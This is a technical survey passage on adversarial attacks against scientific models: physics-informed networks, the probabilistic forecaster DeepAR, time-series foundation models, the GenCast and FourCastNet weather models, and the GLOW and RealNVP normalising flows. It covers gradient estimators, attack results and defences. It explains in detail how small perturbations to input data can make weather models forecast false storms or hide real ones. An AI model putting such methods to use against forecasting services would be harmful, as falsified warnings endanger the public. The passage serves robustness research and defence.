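The proofs apply to every architecture, but only to networks that fit their training data very closely. Peng and Yang require the mean squared training error to be at most a constant times the noise variance divided by $n$, and many networks have a much larger training error. The additional term comes entirely from noise, so by this argument, fitting the training answers exactly does no harm if they come from a deterministic simulator.

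### Attacks on physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network learns the solution of a differential equation from the equation itself. It takes a position, often with a time, and outputs the solution's value $u$ there. For the equation $u''(x)=g(x)$, the residual is $|u''(x)-g(x)|$, the amount by which the network violates the equation at $x$. Automatic differentiation can compute the residual at any point, and training reduces it at a finite set of points.

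If an attacker moves a training point, the correct $u$ usually changes, but the correct residual is still zero. Any nonzero residual the attack finds is therefore error, whether or not the network was accurate at the starting point. Shekarpaz, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022), in *PIAT*, point out that ordinary adversarial training works badly here because it keeps the original label, while moving a point can greatly change the correct answer. They instead recompute the target at the new point. Inside the domain, the target is still a residual of zero, and on the boundary, it is the value of the given boundary function.

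On an equation with the exact solution $\sin(x+t)$, this reduced the test loss from $1.08\times10^{-3}$ to $2.59\times10^{-6}$ when there were 20 boundary points. With 40 boundary points the gain nearly disappeared ($4.87\times10^{-6}$ to $3.98\times10^{-6}$), and with half as many neurons per layer adversarial training increased the loss. The 400-fold improvement with 20 points is doubtful, because in another of the paper's tables the ordinary network's loss is only $5.86\times10^{-5}$ for what appears to be the same setting.

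Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, use the attack to choose new training points. They start PGD from existing training points and follow the gradient that increases the residual, typically for 20 steps of 0.02 within a perturbation budget of 0.1. They add the points with the largest residuals to the training set, retrain the network and repeat.

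The first test used a two-dimensional Poisson equation whose solution has three narrow ridges and three narrow valleys. After training on 500 evenly spread points, the network had a relative error of 4.27 and a largest residual above 6,000, and the attack found residuals of that size too. After 12 rounds, the largest residual was about 3.5 and the relative error was 0.26, which is much better but still a poor solution. After eight rounds, the error was 0.33, compared with 0.91 for uniformly random points and 0.75 for points drawn from a bell curve fitted to the high-residual region. PGD can find many peaks by starting from different points, whereas a bell curve suits a single peak.

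A large residual proves that the network violates the equation, but its solution may still be close to the correct one. *Astral* (2024) gives the example of $\phi''=0$ on the interval from −1 to 1, with $\phi=0$ at both ends, whose exact solution is zero. The function $0.001\sin(100\pi x)$ is never wrong by more than 0.001, yet its residual reaches 99. The tent-shaped function $5(1-|x|)$ is wrong by up to 5, but its residual is zero everywhere except at the kink, which a finite set of test points easily misses.

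Real networks fail in the second way too. *Challenges in Training PINNs* (2024) reports solutions with a relative error of around 1 and a training loss near zero. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with the Allen–Cahn equation, which models how materials separate into phases. The constant zero satisfies this equation exactly but doesn't match the starting state. After the early times, the output of their ordinary network drifted towards zero and stayed there with almost no residual, so an attack launched in that region would have found nothing. They solved this by placing the first training points near the starting time. The attack then moved new points forward in time, from where the solution was already right to where it began to fail. The error fell to 0.018. Training on uniformly random points converged only occasionally, and Li and colleagues chose a run that did, which had an error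 of 0.033.

If the equation is linear, the analysis by Huang and colleagues implies that the solution's error is at most the residual times a constant that depends on the equation. In their Helmholtz example, this constant also measures how steeply the true solution responds, so the same residual allows an error 17 times as large near resonance as further away.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, studied Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, a nonlinear family that describes the lowest achievable cost in a control problem. They proved that for some of these equations with eight or more state variables, a solution can be arbitrarily wrong even when its mean squared residual is arbitrarily small. The largest residual is a better guide, because for a wide class of these equations the solution's error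 goes to zero as the largest residual does. They therefore train against an attack that searches for the points where the residual is largest. However, the guarantee applies to the true maximum, and a gradient search may stop at a smaller local maximum.

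## Attacks on sampled forecasts

A physics-informed network always produces the same output for the same input point, so an attacker can differentiate the output directly. Many forecasting models produce random outputs instead. Running such a model a hundred times on the same data produces a hundred possible futures, and the forecast is their spread or an average over them. To change the forecast, an attacker needs the gradient of an average over random draws.

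### Moving an expected value

DeepAR, a forecasting model in Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, takes a series of past values, such as daily share prices, and computes a bell curve for the next value. It draws a number from that curve, treats it as the next observation, and computes a bell curve for the value after that. Each step has a simple formula, but a ten-day forecast does not, because the curve for the tenth day depends on nine earlier random draws. Users therefore run the model many times and average the results.

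Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, published the first attack on models of this kind. Their attacker chooses a statistic $\chi(y)$ of the future series $y$, such as the return on a share bought today and sold in ten days, and a target $t$ for its expected value. If $q(y\mid x)$ is the distribution that the model outputs for the past values $x$, the attack minimises

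$$\|\delta\|+c\cdot\phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x+\delta)}[\chi(y)],\;t\Big),$$

where $\phi$ measures the distance from the target. The constant $c$ weighs that distance against the size of the perturbation, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. They run the attack with several values of $c$ and choose one that keeps the perturbation within the budget.

The choice of statistic matters because a distribution can change in many ways. An attack on the expected price may not change the forecast's spread, while an attack on the probability that the price will rise by 5% can succeed by widening a bell-shaped forecast without moving its centre.

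The expected value is easy to estimate by averaging $\chi$ over many sampled futures. It is less obvious how to estimate its gradient, because it isn't clear what it means for a number already drawn at random to change with the input. There are two standard ways to do this.

### Two estimates of the gradient

The **score-function estimator** leaves the draws alone and asks how their probabilities change. It starts from the expected value as an integral and moves the derivative inside:

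$$\nabla_\delta\int\chi(y)\,q(y\mid x+\delta)\,dy=\int\chi(y)\,\nabla_\delta q(y\mid x+\delta)\,dy=\mathbb{E}\big[\chi(y)\,\nabla_\delta\log q(y\mid x+\delta)\big].$$

The last step uses the identity $\nabla q=q\,\nabla\log q$. The attacker samples forecasts from the model, multiplies each forecast's statistic by the gradient of its log-density, and averages the products, so the attacker does not have to differentiate the statistic.

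The **reparametrisation estimator** separates the randomness from the input. A draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ is the same as

$$y_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\eta_i ,$$

where $\eta_i$ comes from a standard bell curve that does not depend on the input. Once the attacker has fixed all the $\eta_i$, the whole future is an ordinary differentiable function $g(\delta,\eta)$ of the perturbation, and

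$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\chi(y)]=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\nabla_\delta\,\chi(g(\delta,\eta))\big].$$

Backpropagation computes the gradient for each draw, including the effect of earlier draws on later bell curves. (Attacks on estimated posterior distributions use the same device to differentiate a KL divergence.)

A one-step forecast shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the forecast has a mean of 10 and a constant standard deviation of 1, and its mean changes with the input at rate $s$. The statistic is the forecast value $y$, so the true gradient is $s$.

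For the score-function estimator, the gradient of the log-density is $(y-10)s=\eta s$. A single draw therefore gives

$$(10+\eta)\,\eta s=10\,\eta s+\eta^2 s .$$

This averages to $s$, but its two terms are uncorrelated and have variances $100s^2$ and $2s^2$, so the total variance is $102s^2$. The typical error of one draw is ten times the gradient, and about half of all draws have the wrong sign. Averaging over $L$ draws divides the variance by $L$, so reaching a typical error of 10% of the gradient takes about 10,000 draws. The reparametrised draw is $y=\mu(x+\delta)+\eta$. Its derivative is $s$ for every $\eta$, so the variance is zero and one draw is enough.

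This example is the most favourable case for reparametrisation. If the standard deviation also changed with the input, at a rate $r$, each draw would give $s+\eta r$, with variance $r^2$. The score-function estimator can also do better than in the example if we subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the statistic. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because $\nabla\log q$ averages to zero. Subtracting 10 here leaves only $\eta^2s$, which has variance $2s^2$ and needs about 200 draws for the same accuracy. The formula of Dang-Nhu and colleagues includes no baseline, so their experiments may understate how well the score-function estimator can perform. The omission would matter more for electricity consumption, which is far from zero, than for stock returns, which are close to it.

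Reparametrisation fails on some statistics. Dang-Nhu and colleagues consider one that equals 1 if the share price reaches a given limit and 0 otherwise. A small change in a sampled price almost never changes this statistic, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere and the reparametrised gradient is zero too. The score-function estimator still works for such statistics. Mixtures of bell curves are also hard to reparametrise, because a draw from one has no simple formula like the one above.

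### Stock prices and electricity in 2020

The stock experiments used recurrent networks trained on the share prices of S&P 500 companies between 1990 and 2000. The input was 241 daily prices of one share, and the output was the next 10. Dang-Nhu and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation as the Euclidean norm of the price changes, each expressed as a fraction of the price. A budget of 0.016 allows a change of 1.6% in one price, or 0.16% in each of 100 prices.

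In one test, a trading rule classified a share as "buy" if its estimated return was clearly above the average, "sell" if it was clearly below, and "uncertain" otherwise. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the attack using reparametrised gradients succeeded in 16% more cases than the one using score-function gradients. In another test, a strategy bought the ten shares with the highest predicted ten-day return and bet against the ten with the lowest. It gained about 0.96% without an attack. The attack was designed to reverse the ranking, and a perturbation budget of 0.016 was enough to turn the gain into a loss.

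The attacker is imagined as a trader who nudges prices by buying and selling, but the experiment better fits someone who tampers with a data feed, particularly because the later prices stay the same. The perturbation can also alter prices from nearly a year back, and the attacker computes it only after seeing all of them, which would be hard for a trader to do.

The electricity model read 168 hourly measurements of a household's consumption and predicted the next 24. The attack tried to raise or lower the prediction for the 18th hour by half. With a budget of 1.0 and reparametrised gradients, it lowered the prediction by at least 20% for 70% of the 2,590 test series. If the budget has the same meaning as for shares, it allows a change of 7.7% in every hour of the week. If a household really used 7.7% less all week, its forecast should fall, but by less than 20%.

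When a forecast runs every hour, the same measurement appears in many overlapping inputs. An attack that computes a new perturbation for each input may give that measurement a different false value each time. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) argues that this inconsistency makes such attacks impractical for manipulating real data.

### Time-series foundation models

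Each of the 2020 models learned one kind of series, whereas time-series foundation models train once on data from many fields and then forecast new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six foundation models on eight public data sets, including Seattle road traffic, solar power and US births. Each model normally received 128 past values.

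PGD ran on only four of the six models because Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into discrete bins, which blocks the usual gradient. Of those four, only Moirai outputs a distribution. SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random directions and keeps the changes that help the attack, ran on all six. The table gives the growth in forecast error, averaged over 16 budgets, as a range across the data sets, where 1 means that the error doubled.

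| Model | Growth in error under PGD | Growth in error under SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | not possible | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | not possible | 0.05 to 1.11 |

PGD increased TimesFM's error up to fiftyfold but never tripled the average error of the other three models. Knowing the gradient clearly helped against TimesFM, where PGD caused 10 to 29 times as much error growth as SimBA on the same data. Against TimeMoE, however, SimBA did more damage than PGD on all eight data sets. A white-box attacker can also run black-box attacks, so TimeMoE's small error growth under PGD reflects a weak attack rather than a robust model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks,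 disrupts the gradient.

The attacker may change a share $r$ of the past values, by default the most recent ones, each by at most $\varepsilon$ times the variance of the series. Raising either $r$ or $\varepsilon$ increased the error. The tested values of $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.25 to 1, so in a series with a variance of 1, each changed point could move by up to a whole standard deviation. Because the limit is based on the variance rather than the standard deviation, it depends on the units of the series. A series with a standard deviation of 10 has a variance of 100, so $\varepsilon=0.5$ would allow changes of 50, or five standard deviations, unless the code standardises the series first.

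Some attacks push the forecast towards a chosen target, such as the original forecast turned upside down or given a steady upward drift. These attacks stopped improving beyond a certain perturbation budget and sometimes overshot the target. PGD brought TimesFM's forecasts 58% to 80% closer to targets that changed the whole forecast. When the target changed only part of the forecast, PGD left UniTS's and TimeMoE's forecasts several times further from the target than with no attack. The optimiser failed here, since a perturbation of zero would have done better.

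The gradient was largest for the last values before the forecast. Moirai was also sensitive to values at certain positions, which were the same across data sets, possibly because it processes its input in blocks.

Longer inputs improved ordinary forecasts but made attacks more harmful. When the attacker could alter half of the input values, extending the input from 128 to 512 values increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. But this also raised the number of values the attacker could alter from 64 to 256, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a longer input from that of a larger perturbation.

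Larger versions of a model tended to be more vulnerable to PGD, except for TimesFM, whose 200-million-weight version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-weight version. Zhang and colleagues attribute this exception to the larger version's poor accuracy without an attack, and a relative measure of damage does make inaccurate models look more robust. Under SimBA, vulnerability had no clear relation to size.

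### A diffusion model of the weather

GenCast, a weather model from Google, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the two most recent weather states, to produce a global weather map for 12 hours ahead. Feeding the result back in gives the map for the next 12 hours, and starting again from new noise gives another possible forecast. A diffusion model like this has no formula for the density of its forecasts, so the score-function estimator is of little use. Reparametrisation works in principle, because the starting noise doesn't depend on the observations and, once it is fixed, the forecast is a differentiable function of the input.

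Gradient-based attacks on GenCast are difficult because of the memory and computation they need. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) reports 40 denoising steps for each 12 hours of forecast, so a two-day forecast runs a large network 160 times in a row. Backpropagation would have to go through all 160 runs, storing or recomputing the intermediate values of each one. GenCast's training avoids this by learning one denoising step at a time.

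Earlier attacks on diffusion models denoised in a single step from a randomly chosen noise level. At a low noise level, the output is nearly finished and the input hardly affects it. At a high level, the input matters more, but the result depends heavily on which noise the model drew. Imgrund and colleagues therefore draw two levels for each 12-hour forecast step, one from the noisier half of GenCast's schedule and one from the cleaner half. They denoise from the first level to the second, then remove the remaining noise. This reduces a two-day forecast from 160 network runs to 8.

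The attack takes 50 steps, and for each one it computes the gradient through this shortened forecast with fresh noise. Momentum, which mixes each new gradient with earlier ones, averages out some of the randomness. After each step, the attack shifts each variable's perturbation so that it averages zero over the globe, and shrinks it if its standard deviation exceeds the budget. With one noise level instead of two, the attack moved rainfall forecasts 34% as far, wind forecasts 59% as far and temperature forecasts 72% as far.

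The gradient may not always take so much computation. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) computes the sensitivity of a chosen output by working backwards through a generative flow model's sampling process, in minutes or hours on a graphics processor. An attacker with a more exact gradient might find stronger perturbations than those reported so far.

#### How large the changes were

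Weather services give their models an estimate of the state of the atmosphere on a grid. They make this estimate by combining satellite, balloon and ground data with a recent short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation. The background error is the error of that short-range forecast. Imgrund and colleagues estimated it for each variable and let the attack raise the standard deviation of the total noise by at most 0.25%, which they consider less than one satellite could contribute.

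The perturbation itself is larger than 0.25% suggests. Variances add, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 plus an independent perturbation of 0.071 has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1^2+0.071^2}\approx1.0025 .$$

The largest perturbation is therefore about 7% of the background error. The algorithm can change every variable at every grid point, which is more than 5 million numbers for each of the two input states. In the paper's abstract, the change is given as less than 0.1% of the measurements, but that figure seems to refer to the increase in noise.

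#### What they did to the forecasts

The main test used 100 cities, each with a random date in 2022. For each city, the attack tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain two days ahead. Imgrund and colleagues used the median change over five forecasts. At the full budget, the average changes were:

| Variable | Average change in the forecast | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast |
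|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | +30.7 m/s | about 0.08% |
| Temperature | +24.6 °C | about 0.08% |
| Rain in 12 hours | +221 mm | under 0.05% |

An increase of 0.08% corresponds to a perturbation of about 4% of the background error. The two earlier attacks on diffusion models never produced forecasts of extreme wind or rain within the budget.

The attack could also hide real events. Perturbing the data from two and a half days before the peak of Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, removed the predicted rain from the target region, and the forecast storm dropped its rain over the sea instead. A similar perturbation moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Another replaced part of Europe's 2006 heat wave with temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which overshot so far that forecasters would be suspicious.

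Imgrund and colleagues examined whether a weather service could detect the attacks, assuming that it knows the normal amount of noise exactly and tests for an increase. The test caught about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks. They call these conditions ideal for the defender, but the test measures only the amount of noise. A test for the pattern of an adversarial perturbation might do better.

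A real attacker would face further obstacles. The attack alters the finished grid, but a real attacker would control only some of the measurements that go into it, and data assimilation might weaken the changes. The attacker would also have to keep altering measurements, because a new forecast replaces the old one every few hours. Access to the weights is less of a problem, since many leading weather models are public.

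### FourCastNet and a misleading comparison with noise

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, an earlier weather model that gives one forecast for each input. Because the model makes no random draws, the attacker can differentiate the forecast directly. They tried to make the whole weather map forecast for 24 hours ahead look like the weather expected after 120 hours.

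An attack on all 20 of the model's variables brought the predicted temperatures closer to the false target than to the truth. Changing only one of these variables, the temperature near the ground, had a similar effect. Limiting this change to a rectangle over South America still disturbed the forecast there but did not reproduce the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model dilutes a local change by mixing information between regions. Penalties on extreme values and on abrupt differences between neighbouring points made the perturbation smoother. The paper presents these results as maps, without figures for the forecast error.

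Arif and colleagues also compared the perturbations with Gaussian noise that FourCastNet's developers had added to every input. That noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 and hardly changed the average forecast. By Euclidean length, the temperature attack was 0.565 times as large as the noise, and the South American attack was 0.105 times as large. Arif and colleagues conclude that perturbations smaller than the noise can do more damage than the noise itself.

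The noise, however, covers all 20 variables over the whole globe, while the attacks concentrate on a small part of the input. A fairer measure is the typical change in each number that the attack alters:

$$0.565\times0.3\times\sqrt{20}\approx0.76 .$$

The value of 0.76 is two and a half times the noise. The South American rectangle contains 60,000 of about 20.8 million input numbers, and the same calculation gives 0.59, or twice the noise. If the inputs are in standard deviations, as is usual for such models, 0.76 corresponds to a temperature change of more than 10 °C. The test also compares a single attacked forecast with an average of many noisy ones, whose errors can cancel. A proper control would add noise of the same size as the attack to the same numbers and look at individual forecasts.

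Most of the perturbation's effect on GenCast must come from its direction. A rough comparison with the ordinary errors in GenCast's input supports this. Under the assumptions of Imgrund and colleagues, these errors are at least 14 times as large as the strongest perturbation, yet GenCast forecasts well despite them. A linear approximation supports the same conclusion. With a separate budget for each variable on a grid of 65,160 points, the best perturbation shifts a linear model's output at least 255 times as far as a typical random one. If GenCast were linear, random noise of the attack's size would change the temperature forecast by about 0.1 °C, compared with 24.6 °C for the attack.

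### Whether the atmosphere is just as sensitive

Small disturbances grow in the real atmosphere too. If a slightly different starting state really would lead to a hurricane, GenCast would be right to predict one.

The objection concerns only whether the model is at fault. As with the house seller's false distance, the attack does harm either way, because false satellite data don't change the weather.

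AI weather models mostly lack the butterfly effect, which the popular version of the objection relies on. In this effect, tiny errors grow very quickly at small scales and then spread to larger ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how small random perturbations grow in physics-based and AI models. The smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, while perturbations of any size grew at a slower, steady rate in AI models trained on similar data. An earlier study cited in the paper found that GenCast also lacked the effect.

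Researchers trace this slow growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather, another AI model, has versions that step forward by 24 hours or by 1 hour. The 24-hour version showed slow growth and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version, trained on more finely spaced data, showed fast growth much like a physics-based model's, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

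*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four AI models that produce random forecasts, including GenCast. In all four, errors spread to larger scales, but the models had trouble reproducing the fast early growth of errors at small scales. The clearest evidence of this weakness comes from NeuralGCM, whose forecasts began with very little spread at scales of about 400 km and did not develop the expected amount. GenCast's forecasts already had about the full spread at that scale in the first output, so they provide little evidence about how tiny errors grow. The study covers only one starting date.

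These studies suggest that GenCast's false hurricanes are not a faithful copy of the butterfly effect, but they use random perturbations. A carefully chosen perturbation might grow much faster in the real atmosphere too. Meteorologists have long searched for such perturbations with adjoint models, which compute the gradient of a physics-based forecast with respect to its starting state. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) compares a learned model's gradients with those of an adjoint model of a simulated fluid. This is a more direct test, because a model can forecast well on ordinary data and still respond wrongly to changes in its input.

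The same gradients can also improve a forecast, so a model's sensitivity to small input changes isn't always harmful. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) adjusts the starting state of GraphCast, another Google model, step by step to reduce the forecast error. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), Vonich and Hakim reduced ten-day errors by 86% in this way. The method requires data on the weather that actually occurred, so it can't improve tomorrow's forecast. A better forecast also doesn't prove that the new starting state is closer to the truth, because the adjustment may compensate for errors in the model.

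### Perturbations meant to be plausible

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, want to find changes to the atmosphere that would really prevent heavy rain. For this purpose a perturbation that exploits a quirk of the model is useless. Instead of adding a perturbation to a finished weather state, they intervene while GenCast generates that state. After each denoising step but the last, they move the partly finished state a little in the direction that reduces later rain:

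$$\tilde Z_i=\hat Z_i-\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat Z_i}\mathcal{L} .$$

Here $\hat Z_i$ is GenCast's estimate after step $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the average rain forecast for the target region 12 hours later, and $\lambda$ sets the guidance strength. The remaining denoising steps can smooth away features that are unlikely under GenCast. The perturbation is the difference between the final state and the one GenCast would have produced without guidance.

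They tested the method on all 219 events in 2022 that exceeded a threshold for extreme rain, and compared it with the attack by Imgrund and colleagues. Both methods could change only temperature and wind. The last column gives the method's root-mean-square change in rain outside the target region, as a percentage of the change caused by Imgrund and colleagues' attack.

| Method | Rain removed from the target region | Change in rain elsewhere |
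|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95% | 100% |
| Guidance, $\lambda=1000$ | 31% | 6% |
| Guidance, $\lambda=5000$ | 72% | 16% |
| Guidance, $\lambda=10000$ | 85% | 22% |

Strong guidance removed nearly as much rain as the attack and changed the forecast for the rest of the world much less. In the published examples, guidance moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas, whereas the attack often made it disappear. Since neither method changed the humidity, the missing water suggests that the attack exploits the model.

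Ueyama and colleagues add three tests of plausibility. Extreme rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers of the atmosphere. Guidance changed mostly those layers, while the attack made its largest changes higher up, where they should affect such rain less. This is good evidence that the attack's perturbations are implausible, because it rests on meteorology rather than on another neural network.

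The next test compares GenCast's internal activity on perturbed states with its activity on real weather data. Activity on guided states stayed closer to activity on real data, which is unsurprising because the guided states come from GenCast's own denoising process.

They also gave the perturbed states to GraphCast. In three published cases, guidance clearly reduced the predicted rain in India and Brazil and partly reduced it in Japan, while the attack worked in India and Brazil but not sufficiently in Japan. Three cases are too few to rank the methods. The attack's success in two of them suggests that it doesn't depend entirely on quirks of GenCast, but GenCast and GraphCast learned from the same kind of historical data and may share some errors.

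A better test would be to run the same perturbation in a physics-based weather model. If it died out there but produced a storm in GenCast, the storm would be GenCast's error. Ueyama and colleagues leave this test to future work because it is hard to do fairly. A physics-based model needs a starting state in which wind, pressure and temperature balance one another. A perturbation that upsets this balance may fade within hours, even if a balanced one of the same size would have grown.

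## Attacks on the likelihood a density model assigns

GenCast and DeepAR output distributions over future values. An unconditional density estimator instead scores its own input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, by its log-likelihood. Engineers can use this score to find unusual inputs, such as a medical scan unlike any in the training data. An attacker can lower the score of an ordinary input to cause a false alarm, or raise the score of a strange input so that it escapes notice. (Attacking the input that a conditional distribution depends on is a different problem.)

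### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network that converts a data point $x$ into a vector $z$ of the same length. Training adjusts the network until the converted data look like draws from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of $x$:

$$\log p_x(x)=\log p_z(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right| .$$

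The determinant measures how much the network stretches the space around $x$. For example, a one-dimensional flow might compute $z=2x$. The standard normal density at $z=0$ is 0.399. The network doubles lengths, so the density at $x=0$ is 0.798, and the log-likelihood is $-0.919+0.693=-0.226$. Without the determinant, a flow could get a high score by squeezing all the data towards $z=0$.

A photograph has thousands of pixel values, so computing the Jacobian determinant of an arbitrary network would take too long. RealNVP, a flow from 2017, therefore uses coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of the values unchanged, then scales and shifts the other half by amounts that depend on the unchanged half. The layer's Jacobian determinant is then the product of the scale factors. GLOW, from 2018, adds learned mixing steps between such layers. Both flows compute the log-likelihood exactly, so an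 attacker can differentiate it directly.

### The best attack on a Gaussian

If the network is linear, the flow's density is a Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $K$. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, derived the $L_2$ perturbation that lowers its log-likelihood most. The derivation is easiest along the eigenvectors of $K$, which are the axes of the bell curve. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along axis $i$, $a_i$ the input's distance from the mean along that axis, and $d_i$ the perturbation's component. The log-likelihood then falls by

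$$\sum_i\frac{2a_id_i+d_i^2}{2\lambda_i}.$$

To maximise this with $\sum_i d_i^2=\varepsilon^2$, we introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ and set the derivative with respect to each $d_i$ to zero. This gives $(a_i+d_i)/\lambda_i=2\eta d_i$, and therefore

$$d_i=\frac{a_i}{2\eta\lambda_i-1},\qquad \sum_i\frac{a_i^2}{(2\eta\lambda_i-1)^2}=\varepsilon^2,\qquad 2\eta\lambda_i\ge1 .$$

The perturbation gets shorter as $\eta$ grows, so a simple numerical search finds the right $\eta$. (The theorem in the paper defines the constants in the numerator as $U^\top K$, where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors. That is a matrix, so it must be a misprint. The proof in the appendix has the correct $U^\top(\mu-x)$, whose entries are $-a_i$.)

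Every $d_i$ has the same sign as $a_i$, so the attack pushes the input away from the mean along every axis. The denominator is smallest where the variance is smallest, so the attack favours directions in which the data vary least. If all variances are equal, the input moves straight away from the mean.

At the mean, every $a_i$ is zero and the gradient vanishes. The best perturbation there uses the whole budget along the narrowest axis, in either direction, and lowers the log-likelihood by $\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$. With variances of 1 and 0.01 and a budget of 0.1, the log-likelihood falls by 0.005 along the wide axis and by 0.5 along the narrow one. An input one standard deviation from the mean on both axes, at $(1,\,0.1)$, is easier to attack because the gradient there is nonzero. The best perturbation, about $(0.005,\,0.0999)$, lowers the log-likelihood by 1.5.

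Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the narrow directions are fine patterns in which neighbouring pixels differ. People hardly notice these patterns when they are faint.

#### One perturbation for every input

Pope and colleagues also derived the best universal perturbation, a single $\delta$ for all inputs. Averaging the drop in log-likelihood over the data removes the terms $2a_id_i$, because the $a_i$ average to zero, and leaves $\sum_i d_i^2/(2\lambda_i)$. The attacker should therefore again put the whole budget on the narrowest axis. In the two-axis example, this lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.5, compared with about 1.3 for perturbations fitted to each input. It also raises the log-likelihood of about 31% of inputs, because it moves them towards the mean.

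Refitting the Gaussian to the perturbed data shifts its mean by $\delta$ and leaves its covariance unchanged. Pope and colleagues conclude that the same perturbation works again, so adversarial training fails against universal attacks. They are right, but to attack the original data, the attacker has to reverse the perturbation's sign. In the example, refitting lowers the average log-likelihood of clean data by 0.5, and the reversed perturbation lowers it by another 1.5.

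### Attacks on GLOW and RealNVP

Pope and colleagues attacked the two deep flows using PGD with the log-likelihood as the loss. They measured the $L_\infty$ budget in brightness levels out of 255. They reported scores in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values in the image. A higher score therefore means a less probable image. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, one extra bit per dimension divides the density by about $10^{925}$. A density spread evenly over all possible images would score 8, since each value has 256 levels.

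GLOW gave unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images an average score of 3.4. The attack raised this to 6.3 with a budget of 1, 14 with a budget of 2 and 320 with a budget of 4. If the determinant stayed about the same, a score of 320 means the values in $z$ were typically 21 standard deviations from the centre. On photographs of bedrooms, the score rose more slowly, from 2.4 to 15.2 with a budget of 4 and 36.4 with a budget of 32.

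With a budget of 8, the average score on CIFAR-10 reached 2 million, but Pope and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 scores varied between evaluations at budgets of 8 or more. In their example with the same budget, the score for a picture of a frog rose from 1.6 to only 150, so a few extreme images probably dominate the average. They give no medians, so it is also unclear whether 320 describes a typical image.

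They attacked RealNVP with a budget of 8:

| Attack on RealNVP | Faces (CelebA) | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Uniform random noise | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 14.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 17.9 | 14.4 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 24.9 | 19.8 |

Even ten steps of the attack had a much larger effect than random noise, so the direction of the perturbation clearly matters. The scores were still rising at 50 steps, so the worst perturbation within the budget must raise them further than these figures show.

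#### Giving noise a normal score

The reverse attack starts from an image of random pixels and follows the gradient that increases its likelihood. After 100 steps with a budget of 8, one such image still looked like noise to a person, but its score under GLOW was 4.2, not far from the average of 3.4 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

Testing with random images would not have found this failure, because a density must integrate to one and so can be high only in a small volume. Under any model of CIFAR-10-sized images, at most one image in about $10^{3500}$ can score 4.2 bits per dimension or better. Pope and colleagues show examples of the reverse attack but don't measure how many noise images would pass a detector's threshold.

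### Adversarial and hybrid training

Adversarial training makes a density model more robust by spreading its probability more widely. Pope and colleagues analyse a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in all $n$ directions. The attack pushes every point outwards, so a model fitted to the perturbed points has the same mean but a larger variance. With $\sigma=1$, the variance becomes $1+\alpha$, where

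$$\alpha=\frac{2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|+\varepsilon^2}{n}.$$

For $n=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the new variance is 1.72. The attack now lowers the average log-likelihood by 2.1 instead of 3.6, but the average on clean data falls by 0.6. Some loss is unavoidable here because the density must integrate to one, so raising it at perturbed points lowers it elsewhere.

Pope and colleagues multiply the variance by $1+\alpha$ in every later round, and prove that enough rounds make the model as robust as desired. This requires the perturbed points to move farther out each round. In ordinary adversarial training, the budget limits how far the perturbed points can be from the clean data, so in this example they are the same in every round and the variance stops growing after the first round.

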